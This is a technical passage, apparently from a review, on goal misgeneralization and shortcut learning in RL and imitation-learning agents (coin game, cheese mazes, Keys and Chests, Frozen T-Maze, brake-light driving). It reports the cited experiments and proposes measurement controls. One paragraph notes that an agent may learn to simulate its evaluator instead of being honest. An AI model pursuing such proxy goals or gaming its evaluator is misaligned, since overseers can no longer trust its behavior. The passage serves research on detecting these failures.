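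The thresholds depend heavily on the details of each task. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids marking the positions of the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. The main experiments repeated the dish's grid six times to make the proxy easier to learn. With a single dish grid, all methods resisted misgeneralization somewhat, even at small shares, and additional copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail. The copies make the dish more available in Hermann and colleagues' sense, like larger lettering in HappyFaces.

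Longer training also helped in the dish task. With 0.1% counterexamples, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerance. With smaller shares of counterexamples, however, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. That comparison counts only the steps used to update the agent. Estimating regret takes extra play, and a regret-based run in these two tasks took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

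The researchers counted a level as a counterexample if the cheese was away from the corner or the dish, which is only an approximate test. In about 7% of the randomized levels of the corner task, the mouse cannot reach the cheese, so these levels favor neither goal. If 2% of levels are nominally counterexamples, slightly less than 1.9% are useful ones. In the main ACCEL experiments, edits also could not turn an ordinary level into a counterexample by moving the cheese. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with no counterexamples in the original training distribution. Anyone who claims that a method works without counterexamples should therefore also say whether the method can create them.

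### Reliable reward in the rare levels

Regret-based selection doesn't require the agent or the designer to know the proxy in advance. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train on distinguishing levels once the method finds them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favors the intended goal. They note that research on spurious correlations makes a similar assumption about labels.

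The assumption holds by construction in their mazes, where the cheese earns the same reward wherever it lies. It is less safe when a designer writes a reward function for a complicated task, because the designer often hasn't considered the rare levels. If the reward is wrong in those levels, regret-based selection may concentrate training on the mistake. The mislabeled landbirds in Waterbirds create the same problem in supervised learning, because a method that upweights rare groups also upweights their labeling errors.

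*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that an agent may learn to simulate the evaluation instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The two goals lead to the same behavior as long as the evaluator is right, but the evaluator may make mistakes outside training. To tell the goals apart, an experimenter needs cases the evaluator would get wrong, along with a more trustworthy source of reward for them.

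### Colored keys and several training domains

Colored MNIST also uses two training domains with different correlation strengths, which can carry over too. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) was an early attempt to bring invariant learning to agents. In its colored-key task, a robot in a small gridworld has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The 48 training levels are split evenly between a domain with red keys and one with green keys, and the keys are gray at test.

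Their method, invariant policy optimization (IPO), adapts the idea behind IRM and follows a version by Ahuja and colleagues that treats the training domains as players in a game. Each domain has its own policy, and the robot acts on the average of the policies. The policies take turns in training, each raising the reward in its own domain while the others stay fixed. Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with PPO, a standard training method, applied to the pooled levels:

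| Method | Red keys | Green keys | Gray keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| IPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The scores are average rewards over ten seeds. On gray keys, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.12 for PPO and 0.03 for IPO. The 0.05 difference between the averages is therefore weak evidence, although IPO's results were clearly more consistent.

The task is less similar to Colored MNIST than its name suggests. Red and green keys both open the door, so color never predicts reward and the robot has no proxy goal to learn. The software represents colors as numbers, with 0 for red, 1 for green and 5 for gray, and the robot may fail to recognize a gray key. The average reward doesn't show whether the robot failed more often or took longer. A robot that reaches the goal gets between 0.1 and 1, depending on its speed, and one that never reaches it gets 0. An average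 of 0.80 could mean that the robot always succeeded but took about 56 steps instead of 17, or that it was as fast as before but failed in 15% of levels.

In another of their experiments, a robot learned to open doors with little or no friction in the hinge. When trained with PPO, it learned on three of five seeds to push with the outside of its hook, which works less reliably on stiffer doors. When trained with IPO, it learned to hook the handle on all five. In both cases the robot was trying to open the door, so the difference is between a shortcut policy and a more robust one for the same goal.

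A closer copy of Colored MNIST would put two keys in each level, only one of which opens the door. Shape would always identify the right key, while color would identify it in 80% of levels in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% at test. The experimenter could record which key the robot fetched first and compare levels where color and shape agree with levels where they don't. Because shape is always right, this corresponds to Colored MNIST without flipped labels. To reproduce the original, the experimenter would have to make shape right only 75% of the time.

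## Goals that show only in behavior over time

When a classifier labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, anyone with the correct label can see the error from that one answer. A single action by an agent rarely reveals as much. In the coin game, a step to the right brings the character closer to both a coin in the middle of the level and the wall at the far end. The experimenter has to follow a whole trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode, and even that can be consistent with several goals.

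Shah and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a program that learns a traveler's preferences from two past bookings. She dislikes night flights and high prices, but she dislikes stopovers most of all. Both times she took the only nonstop flight, which flew at night and cost more than at least one alternative. The program happens to learn that she likes expensive night flights, which predicts both bookings as well as her real preferences do. At test, it picks the flight on the list that is worst for her. If one of the bookings had been between a cheap daytime nonstop flight and an expensive nighttime one, her choice would have ruled out the preferences the program learned.

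A trajectory can also fit no goal, as when an agent wanders at random or gets stuck. A low return doesn't distinguish such an agent from one that goes straight to the wrong place.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction. In their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of fixed policies, which they call devices.

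The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a system either from its mechanism or from the goals we attribute to it. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than a goal of reaching the ground does, because the goal doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. For a network that plays go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

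For a trajectory $\tau$, the two mixtures are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and the second over possible devices $d$. The priors $\eta$ measure how plausible each one is before anyone sees the behavior. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}} + p_{\text{dev}})$.

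Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities on a 20-by-20 grid, where a walker moves up, down, left or right and every accessible square is a possible goal. An agent takes a best step toward its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another step otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the walker takes 20 steps, each the only best step toward one particular square. An agent with that goal produces this path with probability 1/21, while a walker choosing directions at random would produce it about once in a trillion attempts. The prior then divides the 1/21 by the number of possible goals, which is at most about 400.

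A device is a table that gives the next action for each combination of its last action and the type of cell in front of it, with some chance of deviation. The table doesn't include position, so a device is a poor explanation of a path if the walker turns in different directions in places that look alike.

The researchers generated four kinds of trajectory, all from random starting points, and scored them by negative log-likelihood. A lower score means a better explanation, and each one-point drop means the likelihood is about 2.7 times higher.

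| Behavior | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old position (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the walker meets a memorized route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new position (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

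For goal misgeneralization, the difference between 30 and 14.1 makes the trajectory about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture. For the capability failure, a difference of about 3 points makes the trajectory about 20 times as probable under the device mixture. That would give a probability of about 5% for an agent, and rounding of the scores can explain the slightly higher figure in the table.

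A score of 69 is poor, though. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log-likelihood of $50 \ln 4$, or 69.3, so the device mixture predicts the moves no better than random guessing. The capability failure is classified as a device only because the goals explain it slightly worse, so "device" can mean that neither kind of explanation works.

The robust walker and the misgeneralizing one both have a probability of 0.9999, so only the condition on test reward separates them. To find out which goal the walker pursued, the experimenter can compare the individual terms of the agent mixture:

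$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

One path may be consistent with the agent heading for any of several squares in the same direction. Paths from different starting points narrow the possibilities, because they converge on the square where the goal used to be.

### What the definition leaves to the experimenter

The scored trajectories came from rules that the researchers wrote to imitate each kind of behavior. The table therefore shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, which is easier than detecting goal misgeneralization in a trained network.

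Applying the definition elsewhere requires a prior over goals. The goals on the grid are squares, which are easy to list, but in the coin game the list would have to include the coin, the wall, the right-hand edge and anything else that might attract the agent. The calculation also requires working out how an agent would pursue each goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and attempts a related measurement in more complex environments.

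The choice of devices matters as much as the choice of goals. Suppose a walker, already facing the right way, crosses the grid in a straight line of 19 steps. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the agent mixture gives this path a probability of about 1/20 times 1/400, or 1/8,000. The device mixture gives it 1/1,540, because a single reaction, "keep going", covers every step. The odds therefore favor a device by about 5 to 1, although the walker may well have been heading for the far side. A richer family of devices would shift the odds further toward a device. If the table also took the walker's position as input, it could store the way to the old goal from every square, and with enough trajectories the misgeneralizing walker would look like a device too.

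For tasks where the possible goals are objects, the scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices offer a simpler model. If object $A$ has the score $s_A$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ in 73% of episodes and $B$ over $C$ in 73%, the model predicts that it will choose $A$ over $C$ in 88%. If the agent instead usually chose $C$ over $A$, it would have no consistent ranking, and the scores would predict its choices badly. But the model only compares objects on the list, so it could not show that an agent simply moves right.

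### Could the agent have reached the target?

Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in a given setting if it can be made to do the task well there with little tuning compared with what learning the task from scratch would take.

In the coin game, a capability control therefore requires training both the already trained agent and a fresh network on levels with moved coins, and counting the steps each one needs. If the trained agent needs only a small fraction of the fresh network's steps, it already had most of the required skills. If both need about the same number, the agent's failure to collect the coin is weak evidence about its goal. The definition doesn't specify how much tuning is allowed, so the experimenter should set a limit before running the comparison.

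A weaker control is to train another agent of the same kind on more varied levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment, agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect it anywhere at test. This kind of network can therefore learn to collect the moved coins, but the result does not establish that the agents trained only with the coin at the end had the same skill. Similarly, the grayscale control for Colored MNIST did not establish what the color-trained network could recognize.

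It also helps to change as little as possible between test levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from the corner task on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Plotting the return for each position gives a map of where the agent succeeds. An agent that heads only for the corner should succeed only where the cheese lies on its route, while one with poor navigation should fail mostly at distant or hard-to-reach positions. Agents trained with more advanced methods or more counterexamples succeeded at more positions. Each map shows only the first of eight training runs, so it describes one agent rather than a method's average result.

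### How often does the agent reach the target by accident?

Success also needs a control, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. To estimate how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would pass through the coin's position if the coin were invisible. A policy that completely ignores the coin should collect visible coins at the same rate.

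This base rate makes it possible to interpret a score. Suppose an agent goes for the coin in a share $s$ of levels and ignores it in the rest, where it still collects the coin with probability $b$. Its total collection rate is then

$$c = s + (1-s)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{c-b}{1-b}.$$

If the agent collects 37% of visible coins and would have run into 30% of invisible ones, $s$ is only 10%. Without the baseline, 37% might look like substantial progress toward the intended goal. The formula assumes the agent gets every coin it goes for, so $s$ is an underestimate if some attempts fail.

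Langosco and colleagues found that even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level misgeneralized less often than the baseline predicts. The coin may have attracted these agents a little, even though they usually ran past it. If so, neither getting the coin nor reaching the end would fully explain their behavior, much as a classifier can rely mainly on the background but still use the bird somewhat.

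The lower misgeneralization rate has another possible explanation. The researchers counted an episode as misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, so an agent that died more often when it saw a coin in an unusual place would also have a lower rate, even if it collected no more coins. Reporting how often the agent gets the coin, how often it reaches the end without it, and how often it does neither would show whether this happened.

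Shah and colleagues got a different result. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that they collected it only by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured the rate of misgeneralization and trained a network without memory on 100,000 levels. Shah and colleagues measured average reward and trained a network with memory on about 100 million levels, using a different training algorithm. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, so an experimenter should measure the base rate for each trained agent rather than take it from an earlier experiment.

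### The wall that the agent could walk through

Moving the coin does not show whether the agent is heading for the wall at the end of the level or moving as far right as it can. Langosco and colleagues separated these two proxies by making the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or turn back after passing through it, while an agent that moves right should keep going.

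The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so its true rate of stopping there is probably below 3%. The wall is therefore not its target, although the results of a test with an ordinary wall would have been consistent with the wall being the target.

A simple reaction, such as "run right and jump when something is in the way", would also take the agent through the wall, just as it would produce the straight walk across the grid. Passing through the wall therefore does not establish that the agent has "as far right as possible" as a goal in any rich sense. A level in which the only route to the right-hand end begins with a long detour to the left could separate these explanations. An agent that seeks the end should take the detour if it can plan that far, while an agent with only the simple reaction would get stuck. Such detours are common in the cheese maze, so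 it is harder to explain an agent that reliably reaches the corner by a simple reaction of this kind.

### When the policy and the value estimate follow different proxies

The agent in the coin game has two outputs. Its policy, also called the actor, chooses actions. Its value function, or critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the algorithm compares the reward the agent got with the critic's estimate and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. At test time, only the policy is used to choose actions, so the critic's estimate does not affect how the agent moves.

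Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also measured how strongly the estimate responds to each pixel. It responded at least as strongly to the end wall as to the coin, though they caution that the coin may still have some influence.

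In the levels with a permeable wall, the policy and the critic disagreed. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The policy then moved the agent through the wall. So the critic follows a proxy based on the wall, while the policy follows one based on direction.

How each part learns helps explain these different results. The critic is close to an ordinary supervised learner. It learns to predict a number from an image, and in every training level, seeing the end wall meant a reward was near. Its reliance on the wall is a shortcut like a classifier's reliance on the background, and still images are enough to expose it. The policy learned which actions lead to reward, and in training, moving right was useful almost everywhere. The two parts share most of their network, but nothing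 forces them to use the same features.

The critic's estimate therefore cannot replace a behavioral test. Someone who looked only at the estimates would conclude that the agent is trying to reach the wall, which its behavior contradicts in all 114 cases. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could also pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the correct values. Experimenters should state whether their evidence comes from actions or from value estimates, because the two may indicate different goals.

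### Keys that are worth having only for a while

Whether a background matches the label is fixed for a given image, but an object's value to an agent can change during an episode. A subgoal, which is useful only as a means to something else, can be worth pursuing early and worthless later.

The Keys and Chests task has this structure. The agent moves through a maze and automatically picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, all of them reachable, the agent can open at most

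$$\min(K, C)$$

chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In training, the number of keys limits the reward, so every additional key makes another reward possible. At test, the number of chests limits it, and half of the keys are useless.

The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this proxy instead of the intended goal because it encountered keys more often than it earned rewards.

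Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the task with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in counterexample levels. An agent can open at most 3 chests in either. It needs another key only while it holds fewer keys than there are unopened chests. This is always true in the ordinary levels, so "get the next key" is never a mistake. In the counterexample levels it is true only for the first three keys, so the agent's behavior fits both goals until it goes for a fourth. With the standard training method, agents continued to misgeneralize until about 10% of training levels had surplus keys.

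This behavior may have little effect on the return. An agent that collects all 10 keys before opening all 3 chests still gets every reward, but later. With the 0.1% discount per step that Langosco and colleagues used, a delay of 100 steps lowers the return by about 10%. A low return can also have other causes. Their agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top right of the screen. That also lowers the return, but mistaking a display for keys in the maze is a different error from collecting more real keys than necessary.

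The experimenter should therefore record the order in which the agent picks up keys and opens chests, and how many surplus keys it collects while chests remain closed. The experimenter also needs a base rate for surplus keys, because an agent heading for a chest will pick up any key on its path. Agents trained in mazes with many keys could provide that rate. Accidental chest openings can also make collecting keys look like a better proxy in training than it is. An agent that collected keys and never touched a chest would get no reward, but in a maze with 10 chests, an agent looking for keys will run into some chests anyway. This happens less often at test, when there are only 3 chests.

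This mixed behavior fits poorly into the simplest version of the agents-and-devices method, which assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version in which an agent can switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. This allows some changes but makes frequent ones unlikely. Langosco and colleagues did not use this version in their gridworld. To interpret a surplus key correctly, a model would also need to represent why the agent pursued the earlier ones.

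### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, another task with a subgoal. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but when a monster runs into an agent that has one, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. A good policy collects shields while any monsters remain, then switches to apples.

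The researchers trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them for 200 steps. These agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so their behavior fell between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

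The experiment also measured how often an agent moving at random collected shields. After the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes collected shields at about that rate, which suggests that they were picking them up by accident. The agents trained on short episodes collected more, which is evidence that they still pursued shields.

In this experiment, the test episode ran longer, and the agents usually created the new situation themselves by destroying the monsters. Unlike in the coin game, no one had to move an object or change the layout.

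## When the agent's own behavior changes the correlation

Agents can change their own situation during training as well as at test, and this affects the data they learn from. The designer decides how often the proxy and the intended goal agree in the levels, but the agent learns only from the states it visits and the rewards it gets there. The proxy and the goal may agree much more often in the agent's experience than the designer planned, or less often.

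### Rewards only for what the agent did

The Waterbirds network received the correct label for every counterexample on each pass through the data. An agent gets a comparable correction only in the counterexample levels where it reaches the intended target. Suppose that 5% of levels are counterexamples and the agent reaches the target in 10% of those. Only 0.5% of episodes then contain a corrective reward. If the agent also succeeds in 95% of ordinary levels, where the proxy and the intended goal agree, about 90% of all episodes are rewarded ordinary levels. The two goals therefore agree in 99.4% of rewarded episodes, although the designer made them agree in only 95% of levels.

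The failed counterexample episodes still give the agent some information, because reaching the proxy without getting a reward is evidence that the proxy is worth less than it seemed.

The 10% success rate in counterexample levels can also change during training. An agent that moves almost at random will sometimes run into a target in an unusual place, but this happens less often as the agent gets better at going straight to the proxy. If its success rate in these levels falls to 2%, only 0.1% of episodes contain a corrective reward, even though the levels haven't changed. The success rate can also rise, because each success makes another more likely. A few chance successes early in training may therefore lead two agents trained on the same levels to learn different goals.

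The same scarcity helps explain why ACCEL did poorly in the Keys and Chests task when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in counterexample levels, which have few chests. A level the agent plays badly can then look like one it has mastered, so the method may not select it.

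### A route that makes location predict the reward

A correlation can appear in the agent's experience even when the levels contain none. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. A policy affects both what the agent observes and what happens to it next, so an observation can predict reward under one policy but not another.

The main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to cross the maze and enter the goal of the same color. It earns 1 point for the matching goal, loses 1 point for the other, and loses 0.1 points for each step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the color until it reaches a goal.

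Once the agent has learned a short route to each goal, it may no longer need to remember the signal while it travels. If it always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower one after a purple signal, its location reveals which signal it saw. The agent's behavior creates this correlation, which the designer did not build into the maze. An agent moving at random could be on either route after either signal.

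The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what would happen if someone placed it in the same situation. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the agent uses. A policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same kind of difference arises in predicting the next state. The operator $\mathrm{do}$ means that an experimenter sets the variables in $\Phi(s)$ and considers every state consistent with them, including those the policy never visits. Suppose the agent uses only its location. Under the learned policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1 point. If an experimenter puts the agent there, it could earn or lose a point, because the signal may have been purple.

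Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze and regularly tested them in a version where ice in the middle pushed them from one route to the other. The average test return rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to their routes.

To check the explanation, the researchers changed only the signal in the agent's stored observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal, which was the intended feature, had a strong influence at the upper right of the maze, near the end of the route. By 100,000 steps, the network had stopped using it there, and the signal mattered only at the start of the route. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the ERM network that trained for a single pass had the lowest worst-group accuracy.

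Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this work as an example of shortcut policies rather than shortcut reward functions. The average return on ice does not show which description fits, because an agent may lose points either by walking directly to the wrong goal or by wandering. Counting how often it entered each goal would help. Suau and colleagues also imagine an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally avoids the printer room on the way to the coffee machine. When the corridor is blocked, it goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy, which looks more like pursuit of the wrong goal.

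The experiments use simple gridworlds designed to produce the effect, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong it is in realistic settings. However, they cite earlier reports of agents that used a timer or background clouds as cues in more complex games. An agent that always follows the same route can use either cue to judge how far it has come.

### Older data and rare states

Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, a method that stores past experience in a buffer and learns from samples of it. When the buffer held 100,000 steps, the agents did well on the ice long after they had settled on a route, because the buffer still contained experience from earlier policies. When it held only 10,000 steps, their test return fell. A description of the training data should therefore include the buffer size.

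Random actions had a similar effect. DQN agents with the small buffer kept their test performance when they continued to explore at a rate of 10%. So did PPO agents when the environment replaced their chosen action with a random one 20% of the time.

This did not work in another of their tasks, Key2Door, where the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. At test time, the agent starts near the door without the key. An agent that has learned to infer from its location that it has the key goes straight to the door.

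Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, measured how strong this correlation is in a slightly different version of the corridor. The table shows how often an agent in the last cell before the door has the key, under five fixed policies:

| Chance of taking the best action | Has the key | Does not have the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
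| 80% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

The agent in this version has only two actions, so a perfect agent would still take the best action 90% of the time if 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones. Random actions at that rate produce hardly any visits to the door without the key, which is probably why they did not help. Starting some training episodes beside the door without the key would supply these cases.

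How training uses the rare cases also matters. Many methods scale each update by an action's advantage, which is the return $Q$ expected after the action minus the average return $V$ expected in that situation. Suppose the estimate of $V$ uses only the agent's location. Let $p$ be the share of visits to that location in which the agent has this particular key status and takes this particular action. Suau proves that

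$$A = (1-p)\,(Q - \tilde{Q}),$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return for all other combinations at that location. Common combinations therefore get smaller updates and rare ones get larger updates. Under the 90% policy, moving toward the door with the key has an advantage of only 0.006, while doing so without the key has one of −0.994. This resembles giving rare groups more weight, but it requires no group labels.

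In three small gridworlds, agents that trained on advantages did well in the changed versions, while agents that trained on $Q$ did poorly. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which undoes the effect, and Suau suggests that this is why the earlier PPO agents failed. Larger batches helped the agents that trained on $Q$ in two of the three tasks. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, but an experimenter who compares training methods should report the batch size and whether advantages are rescaled. Weighting is also limited when the agent almost never reaches the door without the key, because most batches then contain no such case.

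### Unplanned counterexamples and the end of the episode

Exploration can break a correlation only if the agent's behavior created it. In the Frozen T-Maze, one unusual turn is enough to put the agent on the upper route after a purple signal. But if the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, the agent will never find it anywhere else, however much it explores.

In some tasks, the proxy and the intended goal agree at first but diverge later in the same episode. An agent that keeps acting after reaching its target can then produce unplanned counterexamples to the correlation. In the coin game, for example, the agent could stay beside the end wall after taking the coin and get no further reward, which would be evidence that the wall itself gives no reward.

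Langosco and colleagues ended each episode when the agent reached the coin, so the agent never experienced what the wall was worth after the coin was gone. This may have contributed to the critic's high value estimates at the wall. Continuing the episode after the agent takes the coin would test that explanation while keeping the coin's placement the same.

A time limit can hide the same kind of evidence. In Monster Gridworld, the 25-step training episodes usually ended before the agents could experience shields becoming useless, while the 100-step episodes were long enough for them to experience it.

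Ending the episode when the agent reaches either of two targets makes its choice easy to interpret. During training, however, an agent that goes to the dish first cannot then find the cheese, so it misses a reward that might have corrected its behavior. Recording which target the agent reaches first gives the same information about its choice without ending the episode.

### The brake light

In imitation learning, a network learns to act from an expert's recorded demonstrations, so the expert's behavior creates the correlation. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which each input is what the expert saw and each label is what the expert did. The network still faces a new distribution when it begins to act for itself.

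de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks imitate the recordings well, but only the one that cannot see the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

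Suppose that in a recording, the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and the light comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

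The network that sees the dashboard has all the information the other network has, plus a better predictor of the recorded actions. That predictor is an effect of braking, and it works only while the expert is driving. Held-out recordings cannot reveal the problem because the expert was driving in those too.

de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in standard control tasks and Atari games by showing the network the previous action. In Pong, this improved its predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered its score when it played. They also quote earlier results for a simulated car, with and without information about its recent path:

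| Input | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision figures have large reported spreads, 5.72 and 2.55. But the network with more information predicted the expert better and did worse on all three driving measures.

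### Finding out what the expert responds to

To resolve the confusion, de Haan and colleagues first train a single network on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden. The network also receives a list of zeros and ones that marks which features are visible, so each of the $2^n$ possible lists for $n$ features defines a different policy. As in DivDis, several rules fit the data, and further evidence is needed to select one.

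That evidence can come from interaction with the environment. The researchers run different policies, record the total reward of each episode, and shift toward the lists whose policies score best. A car that relies on the brake light would crash, while one that relies on the road would not. After tens of episodes in each of two control tasks, this method performed nearly as well as a network without the confusing feature. GAIL, an established imitation method, needed about 1,500 episodes in the one task where the researchers could compare the two methods.

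Alternatively, the researchers can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. An expert who sees that the brake light is on but the road is empty will not brake. Asking the expert also worked in the control tasks, but not in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

Both approaches need features that can be hidden separately. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of one task together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with interaction and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither rewards nor expert queries. Instead, the experimenter chooses the state in which a demonstration starts. For Key2Door, this would mean recording how an expert acts when starting beside the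 door without a key.

### Shortcuts in recorded robot data

*CUPID* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in a robot that has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or, if another book lies on top, vertically. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but the horizontal one usually occurred with a white background. On a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, because it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. The researchers identified the demonstrations that contributed to the failures and rebalanced the data, which raised success to 84%.

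In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied $\pi_0$, a large pretrained policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. They trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they combined the first camera position with the second instruction, the robot often carried out the first instruction. Its success rate on such new combinations was 20%. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the success rate rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared. The training data still did not include the tested combinations, so breaking a correlation does not always require training on the exact cases that appear at test.

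Adding variety can also worsen generalization. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. One model's success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. A designer who adds new wall colors to a maze should therefore check that each color occurs with several target positions.

Their theory describes how strongly a relevant factor $u$, such as the instruction, and an irrelevant one $v$, such as the camera position, depend on each other in a pooled dataset. Suppose the pool consists of two equally large datasets with no values in common, and the factors are independent within each. The normalized mutual information is then

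$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of both factors in both datasets. If each dataset has one instruction and one camera position, $C$ is 0 and the dependence is complete. If each has four equally common instructions and four equally common positions, $C$ is 8 and the value is 1/3. But the camera position still identifies the dataset and so rules out half of the instructions. Only data that connect the two sets, such as the demonstrations with the third object, can remove that clue.

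### Measuring the experienced correlation

Because the levels alone do not determine what an agent experiences, the experimenter needs to record that experience during training. The first thing to record is how often reward occurs with and without the proxy. Here are invented figures for two stages of training, each with 100,000 episodes and 5% counterexample levels:

| Stage | Ordinary levels solved | Counterexample levels solved | Rewarded episodes where the goals agree |
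|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 38,000 of 95,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 98.7% |
| Late | 90,250 of 95,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 99.9% |

The share of counterexample levels is the same in both rows, but the agent gets five times as many corrective rewards early on. An average over the whole run would not show this change. The number of counterexample levels solved is also more informative than the number generated, though levels in which the agent reached the proxy and got no reward are worth counting separately.

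Some correlations are visible only within episodes. For the Frozen T-Maze, the log should record how often each signal occurred at each location, as Suau's measurements do for the key. Changing the signal in the agent's stored observations at regular intervals then shows whether the agent still uses it. The log alone cannot show this, because two agents with the same experience may rely on different features.

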